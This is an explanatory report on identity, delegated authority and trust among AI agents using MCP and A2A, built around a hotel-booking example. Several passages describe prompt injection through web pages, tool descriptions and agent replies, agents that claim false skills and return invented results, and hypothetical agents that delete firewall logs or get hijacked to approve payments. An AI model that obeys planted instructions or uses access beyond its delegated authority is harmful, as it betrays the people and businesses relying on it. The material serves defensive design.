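# Security and trust when AI agents deal with one another: identity, delegated authority and shared infrastructure

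## What is an agent-to-agent ecosystem, and what does each party in it have to trust?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to work towards a goal over several steps. At each step, it picks an action, carries it out through other software and reads the result. People and companies use agents to write code, answer customers, look things up and, increasingly, buy things. An agent-to-agent ecosystem consists of many agents, run by different owners, that find one another, delegate work and pay for it, together with the protocols, directories and payment services they share. Its security problems come from older ones in computing and commerce, where a business also has to know who is making a request and what that person is allowed to do. Agents add two difficulties. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and a chain of agents can commit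 money faster than a person can review the transactions.

### Agents and their tools

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research institute, wrote *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026) for the Australian government. The report divides an agent into three parts. The model does the planning. The harness is ordinary software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back as new input; it can also stop the agent at checkpoints until a person approves. The scaffold adds extras such as memory and access to particular services. The agent plans, acts and observes in a loop, and Reid and colleagues do not count a system without that loop as an agent. An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts.

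A tool is any outside function or data source that an agent can call, such as a calendar, a database or a weather service. Most agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The application that contains the agent, known as the host, opens a separate connection to each server, meaning each program that offers tools. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* illustrates the exchange with a weather lookup:

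1. The host asks the server for a list of its tools.
2. The server returns an entry for each one: a unique name, a title for people to read, a description of what the tool does and when to use it, and a specification of the inputs it accepts (here a place and a choice of units).
3. The host merges the lists from all its servers and shows the result to the model.
4. The model produces a call that names the weather tool and fills in "San Francisco" and "imperial". The host sends it.
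5. The server runs the tool and returns a line of text with the temperature and the wind, which the model reads before its next step.

Whoever runs the server writes the description in step 2, and the model reads it as part of its input. The Model Context Protocol specification therefore tells developers to treat such descriptions as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and to get the user's explicit consent before the agent invokes any tool. It also states that the protocol itself cannot enforce either rule, so enforcement depends on how carefully the developer of the host has built it.

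The current version of the standard, Model Context Protocol (2026), dates from 28 July 2026. It removes the opening handshake and the continuing session, so every request now carries all the information a server needs to answer it. A server may now put a question to the user only while it is working on a request from that user's side, so every such question traces back to something the user or her agent began. Each request normally includes the calling program's name and version, but that field exists for debugging and compatibility, and a program can put any name there.

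### How one agent instructs another

Unlike a tool, whose maker can list its inputs and outputs in advance, another company's agent plans for itself, may work for hours, and belongs to someone who doesn't want to disclose how it works. Google launched a second open standard, Agent2Agent (A2A), for such agents in April 2025. A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP, in August 2026, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

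The central document in A2A is the Agent Card, a file that an agent's owner publishes to describe it. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists the card's contents as the agent's identity, capabilities, skills, service address and authentication requirements. The card is normally at a fixed path on the owner's web domain, so software that knows the domain can find the agent. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, points out that other agents use the skills entry to decide whether to send the agent work, so the example requests in that entry are "closer to product copy than to documentation".

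After reading a card, the calling agent sends a message. The remote agent either answers at once or opens a task, which has an identifier and a status. The task can be under way, waiting for more input or authorisation, or ended (completed, failed, cancelled or rejected). The remote agent returns the task's output, such as a document or a booking confirmation, as an "artifact". The caller sees the card, the messages, the status and the artifact, but not the remote agent's model, memory, tools or plan. A2A keeps these hidden by design, so that companies can cooperate without opening their systems to each other. As a result, the caller cannot see how the remote agent arrived at an answer.

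A2A also does not include a directory. An owner who does not already know the right domain has to use a curated catalogue or enter the address by hand. There is no standard interface for such catalogues, according to the A2A Protocol project's page on discovery.

### Credentials, signatures and hostile text

Authentication means checking who is making a request, and authorisation means deciding what the requester may do. A hotel authenticates a guest by checking their passport and authorises them by issuing a key card that opens only their room. A system can get one right and the other wrong, just as a hotel might give an impostor the key to the right room or give a genuine guest a key to every floor.

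An **access token** is a credential, the digital counterpart of the key card. A server issues it with stated permissions and usually an expiry time, and the agent attaches it to its requests. The simplest kind works for anyone who holds it, including a thief, while stricter kinds also require a secret key that its owner never shares.

A **digital signature** is a value that the owner of a secret key computes from a document using that key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the document was signed with the secret key and hasn't changed since. The signature does not establish who owns the key or whether the document is true.

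**Prompt injection** happens when an agent reads text in a web page, an email, a tool description or another agent's reply and wrongly treats it as an instruction. This happens because language models follow instructions they find in content and cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's, according to a post on tool risks from the Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026). An agent misdirected this way still has its genuine identity and valid token, so it passes both of the checks above.

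Lotfi and Karim (2026) observe in *Securing Agentic AI* that the capabilities on an agent's card are its owner's claims, which A2A has no way to test, so a malicious agent can claim skills it lacks, receive sensitive work and return invented results. Version 1.0 of A2A, which its maintainers froze in March 2026, specifies how to sign a card and check the signature, which stops a third party from altering the card in transit. The caller must still decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key with the job, as Ghumare stresses in the second part of the guide.

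### A hotel room for at most €300

This report uses the following example from here on. A traveller asks her personal agent to book a hotel room in Lisbon for at most €300 for the whole stay, including taxes. Her agent finds a travel company's Agent Card and sends the request to that company's agent. The travel company's agent contacts a hotel's agent, which looks up available rooms through an MCP connection to the hotel's reservation system and quotes €280. The travel company's agent accepts and pays with the traveller's money. A confirmation then passes back along the chain to the traveller.

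The booking involves three agents, at least three organisations, and one person, who typed a single sentence. Suppose the hotel's agent had quoted €320, over the €300 limit. Under A2A, the travel company's agent can set its task to "authorisation required", and the traveller's agent can pass the question to her. Changing the status does not itself grant permission. This process helps only if the limit reached the travel company unaltered and its agent stopped when it should have.

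An agent can exceed a limit of this kind without an attacker being involved. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in a sentence that is accurate but omits the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent makes its usual assumptions about both and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. If the chatbot had used a form with named fields, the empty fields would have stopped the purchase.

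In the Lisbon booking, the parties that have to trust are the people and companies behind the agents. The table lists what each of them accepts without proof and what MCP and A2A let them check.

| Party | What it takes on trust | What it can check |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller | Her agent applies the €300 limit as she meant it, ignores stray instructions in what it reads, and shares no more of her data than the booking needs | The approvals and confirmations that her app chooses to show her |
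| Company running her agent | The travel company's agent does what its card describes, respects the limit and reports truthfully | The signature on the card, the status of the task, the confirmation |
| Travel company | The request reflects what a real customer wants; the hotel's agent speaks for the hotel, and the room exists | The credentials of the agent that called it; the hotel's card |
| Hotel | Somebody with the right to spend this money has approved the booking, and will not dispute the charge | The travel company's credentials |
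| Payment provider | The owner of the money agreed to this purchase at this price | Nothing within A2A, which leaves payment to separate protocols |

The hotel's row shows the largest gap. Lotfi and Karim explain that A2A establishes identity for each connection and does not carry it along the chain, so every agent knows only its immediate caller. The hotel can verify that the travel company's agent is calling, but it has no standard way to learn that a traveller exists or that she set a limit. All five parties also rely on the companies that supply the language models, whose behaviour they cannot inspect from the outside.

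### Who can impose controls

The amount of this trust that a party can replace with checks depends on who governs the agents it deals with. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that all the interacting agents share.

- **Singular governance.** One organisation runs every agent. It trusts them because it knows where they came from.
- **Federated governance.** Several organisations accept a common set of rules, by agreement among themselves or as the condition of using somebody's platform. The arrangement mediates their trust, although their interests differ and each one's agents remain opaque to the rest.
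- **Open environments.** Agents meet on public infrastructure with no authority over the whole. Reid and colleagues make distrust the starting point here: each side contains and verifies every interaction, and any common standards are voluntary.

If the travel company and the hotel both trade on one marketplace, the link between them is federated. But the traveller's agent found the travel company through a card on the public web. The weakest common governance determines the tier, so that link puts the whole booking in the open tier.

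The controls that Reid and colleagues recommend for a single organisation require power over both agents in an exchange. The organisation can make its agents hand over work on fixed forms, compare the final result with the original request, have a different model check the output, log what each agent received and how it interpreted it, and return the system to an earlier state when something goes wrong. The company running the traveller's agent has power over only that agent. It cannot oblige the travel company's agent to use its form, read that agent's logs, find out which model it runs on, or undo an entry in the hotel's reservation system. Under federated governance, a contract or a marketplace's rules can supply some of these powers. In an open ecosystem, the company can restrict its own agent, verify any proof the other side offers, and support shared infrastructure such as identity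 registries and reputation systems.

Ordinary deterrents are also weaker for agents. A travel clerk who overspends can be fired, but the threat of dismissal or liability does not deter an agent, which may exist only for the length of one task. Reid and colleagues conclude that every agent needs an identifiable person or organisation who answers for its actions. A company can identify that party by keeping records, but strangers dealing with each other on the open web need an identity system that both sides accept.

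Full control does not guarantee good results. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which miscoordination between agents caused about one in three failures of multi-agent systems. They also cite a study of agents working in sequence, in which later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier mistakes. But a single organisation with full control can find the fault and change the system.

### How far deployment had gone by mid-2026

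Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups, and found two common kinds of agent. One was the internal assistant for coding, research or scheduling, whose output a person or a program can check. The other was the customer-facing agent with a narrow job, such as extracting data from submitted documents or answering queries from a handbook. Deliberate coordination between agents was rare, and the main exception was coding products that split a job among several worker agents. When customer-facing systems chained agents together, one agent usually passed the complete request to the next and stopped, so often only one was active at a time. The evidence is thin because the report gives no counts and thanks only ten people for advice on industry practice, though they had direct knowledge of their firms' systems.

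A week later, the standard's new host, the Agentic AI Foundation, reported more activity. Its *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) claims that more than 150 organisations back A2A and that it is in production use in finance, supply chains and mobile phones. Much of its list concerns cloud platforms from Google, Microsoft and Amazon that support A2A, which shows that their customers can connect agents but not how many do. Its best example is Huawei, which has made A2A the standard link between Celia, the assistant built into its phones, and agents inside other companies' apps. Tencent's WeChat is among the first large apps to connect. These agents work across company lines but under a platform owner's rules, which is much closer to federated governance than to unknown agents dealing with each other on the open web.

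Figures published since then mostly describe agents in general. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026) report that 40% of respondents from companies with revenues above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. In November, EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* reported that 48% of 1,667 senior executives said agents act across workflows, and 75% said governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action. IBM and Oxford Economics had collected those answers between April and June, so they cover the same months as the Australian report. An agent that acts across workflows may never deal with another company's agent. MCP, whose developer kits connect agents to tools, is plainly in wide use. Anthropic's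 *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put downloads of those kits above 400 million a month.

*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026), published in October, points towards more caution. It reports an August VentureBeat survey in which 56% of respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents let them make some changes to live systems on automated checks alone, or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. Some of the fall may be due to differences in who answered, but it fits what executives told IBM about delays. None of these figures contradicts the finding that companies seldom connect their agents to one another on purpose.

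Companies may end up connected to outside agents anyway. Consumers already run general-purpose agents such as OpenClaw and Hermes, which pursue open-ended requests with little supervision and don't need a compliance department's approval. Reid and colleagues report that these agents have begun to appear as "users" of services designed for human customers. In their framework, they treat the move into open environments as a deployment decision, but they also warn that a customer's agent can bring an outside, independently governed system into what a company thought was its own system. A hotel that installs a booking assistant for its guests may be dealing with other people's agents before anyone at the hotel has decided to allow it.

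## How can anyone tell which agent they are dealing with and whom it acts for?

A service often cannot tell an agent from its user, because the agent logs in with the user's password. If the traveller in the Lisbon example has an account with a hotel chain, the quickest way to let her agent use it is to give the agent her email address and password. The hotel's system then records the agent's visit as hers. Engineers have built several ways for an agent to identify itself instead. Some show which program is making the request, some show which company runs it, and at least one shows only that the agent is linked to a human being.

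### Agents that log in as their users

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes security guidelines that federal agencies and many companies follow. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 NIST blog post, security specialists Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo report that people now commonly give agents both their personal and workplace credentials. They object mainly because accountability is lost. If the traveller's agent cancels the wrong booking, the hotel's log shows that her account cancelled it, but neither she nor the hotel can prove whether she or the agent did it. The log doesn't provide non-repudiation, the security term for evidence of who took an action that is strong enough to stop them from denying it later. Payments and exchanges of health records depend on such evidence.

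A shared password also lets the agent do everything in the account that the traveller can, and she can shut the agent out only by changing the password.

Developers take a similar shortcut with API keys. An API key is a long string that a service issues to a customer's software, and it often stays valid until somebody cancels it. Any person or program with a copy can use the key, so it does not prove identity. It also usually gives access to the whole service rather than one function. Developers leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, and an agent that carries a key from tool to tool creates more places where it can leak.

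Agents that run on a user's own computer, as many coding agents do, raise the same problem even when no one types a password. They run commands under the user's account with her permissions, and her employer has no central list of these agents. NIST recommends confining them to a sandbox, a walled-off part of the machine. It also warns that an MCP server could use the questions it can put to a user to request her password. The protocol's documentation tells developers not to request sensitive information that way.

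The post gives no figures for any of this. Fisher and Galluzzo drew on public comments and talks with companies. These sources show that specialists keep running into the problem, but not how many agents work this way. Fisher and Galluzzo think it will persist among consumers until the secure method is also the easiest.

Their remedy is to give each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. The industry mostly agrees. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a survey of responses to a separate NIST enquiry, lists Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy, Cloudflare and Ericsson among those wanting agents to have unique credentials that others can verify and an owner can cancel at machine speed. Several of these companies sell identity services, so their agreement is partly commercial.

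Alan Chan and colleagues proposed something similar in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), before most of the current protocols existed. Each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, would have an identifier that other parties could use to look up information about that instance. Nobody has built this as a single universal scheme, but different groups have developed separate parts of it.

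### Proving which program is calling

A company that runs agents on its own servers can do without stored passwords. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), name the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) as one way to do so. SPIFFE gives an identity to a "workload", which is any running program, and a companion system called SPIRE does the checking. For a travel company's booking agent, it works like this:

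1. An administrator writes a rule in advance. It might state that a program running from a certain software image, under a certain system account, is the booking agent. The rule assigns the program a name within the company's "trust domain", the set of systems that accept the same signing keys.
2. A SPIRE helper on each machine proves to a central server which machine it is on, for example with a document that the cloud provider has signed.
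3. When the booking agent starts, it asks the helper for an identity and presents no password. The helper asks the operating system which program is calling and compares the answer with the rules.
4. If they match, the agent receives a secret key and a certificate that links the key to its name. The certificate lasts an hour by default, and the helper replaces it before it expires.
5. When the agent contacts another service, it presents the certificate and proves that it holds the key.

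A valid certificate shows that the caller is the program the company registered, running where it should. A thief who copies the certificate and its key can use them only until the certificate expires. But the certificate does not show whom the agent is acting for. The travel company's booking agent may serve thousands of customers under one name, and South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* treats agents that act for several users as a separate problem. The hotel also cannot verify the certificate until it has agreed to accept the travel company's signing keys.

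The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's core standards, has a project called Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) that is meant to make such identities work across different systems. In WIMSE's design, a program holds an identity token that contains its public key, and it signs each request with the matching secret key. An intermediary that copies the token cannot use it without the secret key. NIST counts WIMSE as an emerging standard that builds on SPIFFE and similar protocols.

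### Tying a token to its holder

The usual alternative to sharing a user's account password with an agent is OAuth, a standard that MCP uses as its main method of authorising agents. The traveller logs in on the hotel chain's own site and approves certain permissions, and the chain issues an access token to her agent. The agent never sees her password, and she can cancel the token without changing her password. But an ordinary token works for anyone who holds it.

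Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an extension of OAuth, removes much of that weakness:

1. The agent's software creates a pair of keys and keeps one of them secret.
2. When it asks for a token, it sends the public key and a short statement signed with the secret key. The server issues a token that contains a fingerprint of the public key.
3. With every later request, the software sends the token and a newly signed statement. The statement includes the web address, the type of request, the time and a fingerprint of the token.
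4. The service checks the signature, confirms that the key matches the fingerprint in the token, and rejects a statement that is old or describes a different request.

Someone who finds the token in a log file fails at step 4, but someone who has taken over the agent's computer may pass, because the secret key is there too. DPoP also shows only that the party using the token is the party that obtained it, so the service still needs other evidence of who that party is.

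NIST recommends DPoP along with tokens that expire quickly, carry narrow permissions and work at only one service, all of which are available now. In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on preventing token theft. Consumer agents are further behind. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is looking at ways to give an agent its own credential, bound to its user's identity, but Fisher and Galluzzo describe that work as in its early phases.

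### Signatures that a stranger can check

Most of the agents that reach a hotel's website will come from companies the hotel has no agreement with. Websites have traditionally recognised automated visitors by a line of text in which the program names itself, or by the network address it comes from. Anyone can put a well-known company's name in that line. Network addresses change, and customers of the same cloud provider may share them.

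Web Bot Auth, which engineers have developed through an IETF working group, replaces these clues with signatures. An agent's operator publishes its public keys at a fixed address on its own web domain, and the agent signs each request to a website. The signature covers the site's name and the period for which it is valid. Including the name prevents a site from reusing the signature at another site. The site fetches the operator's public key and checks the signature. Many sites leave this check to a content delivery network such as Cloudflare, and doing so also lets the network turn agents away.

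When the check succeeds, the hotel learns which domain's operator sent the request, but not which user the agent is working for, or whether there is one.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, applies the same kind of signature to shopping. Visa approves an agent and lists its public key, and the merchant checks requests against that list. The signature covers the merchant's site and the specific page, expires within minutes, and indicates whether the agent is browsing or paying. The agent can also send payment details and data that helps a merchant recognise an existing customer. This gives the hotel better evidence of whom the agent acts for than Web Bot Auth does. But the hotel has to rely on Visa's vetting, and a recognised customer may not have agreed to this particular purchase.

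A2A's signed Agent Cards work in the opposite direction, by helping the caller check the agent it is about to use. The card's owner puts the file into a standard form, so that differences in spacing or order do not matter, and then signs it. The caller puts its copy into the same form, obtains the owner's public key and checks the signature. Signing is optional, and it adds little when the caller downloads both the card and the key from the owner's domain, because a secure web connection already confirms the domain. It is more useful when the caller gets the card from a catalogue or another third party that could have changed it.

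### The company or person behind the key

A domain name is weak evidence of who is behind it. Anyone can register a plausible name for a Lisbon hotel and sign an Agent Card with a valid key. A hotel that wants to know which legal entity it is dealing with needs a third party to confirm that the entity controls the domain.

Verifiable credentials are one way for an agent to show which company it acts for. An issuer, such as a business registry, signs a set of statements about a company and gives the company the signed credential. When a hotel's agent asks a travel company's agent for proof, the travel company's agent presents the credential and signs a random value that the hotel's agent has just chosen. This shows that it controls the company's key and is not replaying an old answer. The hotel's agent checks both signatures and whether the issuer has withdrawn the credential. It does not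 have to contact the issuer about the booking.

The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees a worldwide system of 20-character codes that identify companies in financial transactions. It now offers a digital version in which a chain of signatures runs from GLEIF through approved issuers to a company, and then to people who hold named roles there. *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector* (McConvey, 2026) lists GLEIF and FIDO among the organisations building ways to verify agents and obtain human approval. *Who verifies the verifier?* (Singal, 2026) presents the view of Indicio, a company that sells verifiable credentials, that these credentials could carry an agent's delegated authority as well as its identity. A credential is only as reliable as the issuer's checks. If a registry accepts a shell company with a false address, the signature on the company's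 credential will still be valid.

World ID addresses a different problem, whether there is a person behind an account at all. It comes from World, a project that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded. To enroll, a person visits a device called an Orb, which photographs her irises, and the system checks that she has not enrolled before. Her phone stores a secret and can later produce a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that she holds one of the enrolled secrets without revealing which one. She can link her agent's key to her World ID, and a website can then tell that a unique person is behind the agent. If she runs twenty agents, the site can count them as one customer.

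The site does not receive her name, and it has no evidence that she wants the room her agent is booking. She may also have lent or sold the use of her World ID to someone else.

Vendors often sell combinations of these checks as "know your agent", after banks' "know your customer" checks. Typically, a marketplace verifies the business that runs an agent, registers the agent's key, records what the agent may do and withdraws approval if it misbehaves. No common standard defines the phrase, so a merchant has to ask which facts a vendor has checked. McConvey (2026), in *AI agents expose the gap between identity and authority*, reports that three vendors, Darwinium, Raonsecure and PlainID, are concentrating on trust and authorisation that continue after an agent has logged in.

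The table sets out what the hotel, or another service in its position, learns from each method.

| Method | What a successful check shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| User's own password | Somebody knows the password | Whether a person or an agent is calling |
| API key or ordinary token | The caller has a copy | Who the caller is, and whether the copy is stolen |
| SPIFFE or WIMSE identity | The caller is a program that a known organisation registered | Which customer it is serving |
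| DPoP | The caller holds the key to which the server tied the token | Who owns the key |
| Signed Agent Card | The key's owner wrote this description, and nobody has changed it | Whether the description is true |
| Web Bot Auth | The operator of a certain domain sent this request | Which user, if any, is behind it |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa has approved this agent; the merchant may also recognise the customer | Whether the customer agreed to this purchase |
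| Credential for an organisation | An issuer vouches for the legal entity that controls the key | Whether the entity is honest or competent |
| World ID | A unique enrolled person has linked herself to the agent | Who she is and what she wants |

A service can combine several of these. If the hotel in Lisbon asked for a signed request and a GLEIF credential, it would know with some confidence which travel company was calling. It could connect the traveller to the request only if her permission were also passed down the chain in a form that the hotel could check.

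### NIST's project

NIST is trying to turn these standards into instructions that a company could follow. Its concept paper, by Booth and colleagues, was open for comment from 5 February to 2 April 2026 and proposes a laboratory demonstration with commercially available products, followed by a practice guide. Besides MCP, OAuth and SPIFFE, the candidates include OpenID Connect, which lets one service confirm a user's login to another, and a standard for creating and deleting accounts across many systems at once. The paper also considers a method of writing detailed access rules that can change with circumstances.

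Much was still unsettled when NIST asked readers what information an agent's identity should contain and whether that identity should last beyond a single task. It also asked what would count as strong authentication for an agent, and how to bind an agent's identity to a human's when a person has to approve an action.

Booth and colleagues limit the first stage to agents inside an enterprise, where the organisation can see and control both the agents and the systems they use. Their examples are office assistants, security analysis and software development. They explicitly exclude external agents from untrusted sources, although they might take up public-facing or personal agents later. The first stage therefore doesn't cover the Lisbon booking, in which the hotel receives a request from a company it may never have heard of.

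The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a November conference talk. In the meantime, NIST began to publish guidance. The August post ended with a promise of principles for durable design, and the second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Harold Booth, Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy, 2026), appeared on 27 October.

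The demonstration is still some way off. In mid-November, the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the status as "Soliciting Comments". ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", where the February paper had "AI".) The centre had released a summary of the responses, opened an online hub for its material and replaced fixed comment periods with continuous review. It had not yet released a draft project description, and Galluzzo's listing also described the project as "planned".

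The US government has the same problem with its own agents. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (August 2026) reported that the intelligence official Doug Cossa said the government did not yet have a unified system across agencies for establishing AI agents' identities.

### Extend the existing standards, or start again?

Fisher and Galluzzo argue that the security mistakes made with agents are mostly old ones. Organisations have struggled for decades with shared passwords, keys that never expire and overly broad permissions, and standards for these problems already exist. An organisation that uses these standards now can adopt agent extensions as they mature. On this view, a new identity system would delay fixes that companies could make today.

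Other specialists accept much of that. In the filings that the Technology Policy Institute surveyed, commenters agreed that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines were the right foundation but incomplete for agents. The OpenID Foundation (2026), whose members maintain OpenID Connect, told NIST that people and agents expect detailed answers from identity systems that are still maturing in use. This suggests that part of the problem is slow adoption, which a new standard would not fix.

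One group of critics wants NIST to widen its list. In *Re*, a comment on the concept paper, astral100 (2026) calls the focus on enterprises well founded but asks NIST to add decentralised identifiers, a World Wide Web Consortium standard. The holder of such an identifier proves control of it with a secret key, and other parties look up the matching public key in a document attached to the identifier. No single company has to issue all the identifiers. As a working example for open networks, astral100 offers the AT Protocol, the technology behind the social network Bluesky. Accounts there can change hosting companies and keep their identity. One weakness of the example is that most of these accounts depend on one central directory for looking up their keys.

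Hushmesh, a cryptographic identity company, raises a more fundamental objection in a comment under NIST's August post. It argues that an agent inherits the weaknesses of whoever runs it, including those of the organisation's servers, staff, key storage and internal policies. Anyone who accepts the agent's credentials relies on all of these without being able to inspect them, and the hidden dependencies add up when agents from several organisations work together. Hushmesh concludes that extending existing systems will not be enough. It says agents, people, organisations and grants of authority need linked cryptographic identifiers, so that others can verify the dependencies too.

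Hushmesh describes the dependence accurately. Under SPIFFE, whoever controls the travel company's SPIRE server can issue a certificate in the booking agent's name, and the hotel would see nothing wrong. It is less clear whether a new foundation would remove the problem. A chain of cryptographic links can show that a certain administrator approved a certain agent, but not whether the administrator was honest or had been bribed. Similarly, a decentralised identifier can show that the same party still holds a key, but somebody else must vouch for that party's legal name.

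The disagreement depends largely on where agents will meet. Inside one company, or on a marketplace whose owner sets the rules, an administrator can decide which keys everyone accepts, and the existing standards fit well. Most deployments that Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 were of that kind. Between strangers on the open web, nobody has that authority, and NIST has put off that case. The critics have identified a real gap, but many of them sell something to fill it, and they argue in their comments from how systems are designed, not from trials of them.

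### Cheap identities and privacy

A key pair costs nothing to create and a domain costs a few euros a year, so one person can give each of a thousand agents its own valid identity. Those agents could each claim a new customer's discount, hold a room they don't intend to pay for, or praise the same travel company in reviews. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. John Douceur, who introduced the term in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), showed that a system without a central authority to vouch for identities cannot rule out such attacks under realistic conditions.

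Reputation is also less reliable when identities are easy to replace, because an agent with a bad record can return under a new name. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick modelled a community where members could do this and found that it had to distrust all newcomers, including honest ones. Their preferred remedy was an identifier that each person could obtain only once. World ID is meant to provide something similar, and a GLEIF credential makes new identities more expensive because each one needs a registered legal entity.

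The more firmly an identifier is tied to one person, the more useful it is for tracking her. If the traveller's agent signs every request with the same personal key, her hotel, airline and pharmacy can compare records and reconstruct much of her life. Web Bot Auth exposes less, because the key normally belongs to an operator with many users. World ID is designed to give each site a different identifier for the same person, so that sites can't use it to match their records.

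The strongest objections to World ID concern enrolment, when people hand over biometric data they can never change. Spain's data protection authority ordered the project to stop collecting such data in March 2024, and Kenya's High Court ordered it in May 2025 to delete the data it had collected in Kenya. World responds that websites never receive the iris data, but this does not show that people properly consented when the Orb scanned their irises.

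Some engineers favour anonymous tokens as a compromise. An issuer checks once that a user is entitled to, say, fifty requests a day, and signs fifty tokens in a way that prevents it from recognising them later. A site can accept a token and enforce the limit without learning who the user is. The drawback is that nobody can trace a token back to the user if something goes wrong. That seems acceptable when an agent is only comparing room rates, but when it books a room that will sit empty if the booking falls through, the hotel has good reason to want someone it can hold accountable.

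### Verified agents that misbehave

None of these checks shows what an agent will do next. A properly registered travel company can be dishonest, and an honest company's agent can misread a request or follow instructions planted in a web page. NIST warns that an agent with strictly limited permissions may still exploit a software flaw to reach its goal, or pick up an old credential that somebody forgot to cancel. One reader of the August post objected that permissions limit what an agent can access but not what it does with that access. Another pointed out that the work can drift from what the user intended when an agent changes tools or passes the job to another agent, even if every identity is known and every permission is valid.

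Asking the user to confirm each step would catch some of that drift, but people who get too many requests start approving them without reading them.

Better records can help people work out afterward which agent acted and for whom. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions asked for durable logs that separate what a person intended from what the agent did. Atsign, a company that makes identity software, described a simple version in a comment under NIST's post. Each agent gets a name under the person it works for, so the log shows that Alice's agent acted on her authority, rather than recording the action as Alice's own.

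Such a record helps the hotel deal with a bad agent. Suppose the travel company's agent reserves forty rooms by mistake and cancels them the night before. If the agent had used customers' passwords, the cancellations would seem to come from forty unreliable guests. With a signed identity, the hotel would still have forty empty rooms that night, but it could block the agent's key and bill the travel company.

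## How does a user's permission pass down a chain of agents without growing?

A hotel that knows which company's agent is calling still has to decide what that agent may do. OAuth handles this well when the traveller's own agent books directly with a hotel chain. In the Lisbon booking, however, her request reaches the hotel through a travel company, so the hotel cannot check her €300 limit unless somebody passes it along in a form that prevents anyone on the way from raising it.

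### Permission in one step

Engineers designed OAuth to let one online service use a person's account at another. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, give the example of a calendar that reads a user's itinerary from an airline. An AI agent can use OAuth in the same way. If a traveller wants her agent to use her account with a hotel chain, the agent first asks the chain's authorisation server for specific permissions, known as scopes, such as "view bookings" and "make bookings". She approves these scopes on the chain's own site, and the agent receives an access token that covers only them.

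The token keeps working after she closes her browser, which suits an agent that may need hours to find a room. The hotel chain defines the scopes, issues the token and checks it, so no other company has to interpret them. But "make bookings" is a coarse permission that doesn't limit the price, so her €300 limit exists only in the instructions she gave her agent.

### The second step and the confused deputy

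The traveller's agent now passes the job to a travel company. The agent could hand over its token, but the token works at only one hotel chain, and it would let the travel company do everything the agent can do there. So the travel company uses its own account with the Lisbon hotel. That account may cover any room at any price for any customer, and the hotel checks the account without checking the traveller's limit.

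A similar gap exists between agents and their tools. MCP's authorisation rules cover the link from an agent to an MCP server. According to South's white paper for the OpenID Foundation, when that server needs data from another system, such as Salesforce or GitHub, developers often build their own way for it to get permission. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that NIST's project and industry guidelines both identify the lack of a standard format for delegation chains as an obstacle to enterprise adoption.

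The gap allows a mistake that the programmer Norm Hardy named the "confused deputy" in 1988. The deputy in his account was a compiler that customers used on a shared computer. It had permission to write to a system directory because it stored usage statistics there, and the same directory held the billing records. A customer told the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records. The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and the computer checked only the compiler's permission.

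Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States describe the same problem in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). In one hypothetical case, an employee outside the IT department asks an agent that installs security updates to delete the firewall's logs as well. The agent deletes them because it can write to any file. In another, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent, then uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because they record a trusted agent doing what it had permission to do.

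In the Lisbon booking, the travel company's agent could become the deputy. Anyone who misleads it can spend up to the limit of the company's account, whatever the traveller agreed to.

### Authority that can only shrink

The usual remedy is a rule called attenuation. Let Scope(i) stand for the set of things that the agent at step i may do. The rule is:

Scope(i+1) ⊆ Scope(i)

Everything an agent may do must be something that the agent before it in the chain could also do. In the Lisbon booking, the scopes might be:

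- **Scope(0), the traveller's agent:** book one room in Lisbon on her dates, for at most €300 including taxes, before midnight.
- **Scope(1), the travel company's agent:** the same, but only at one of three hotels that she likes.
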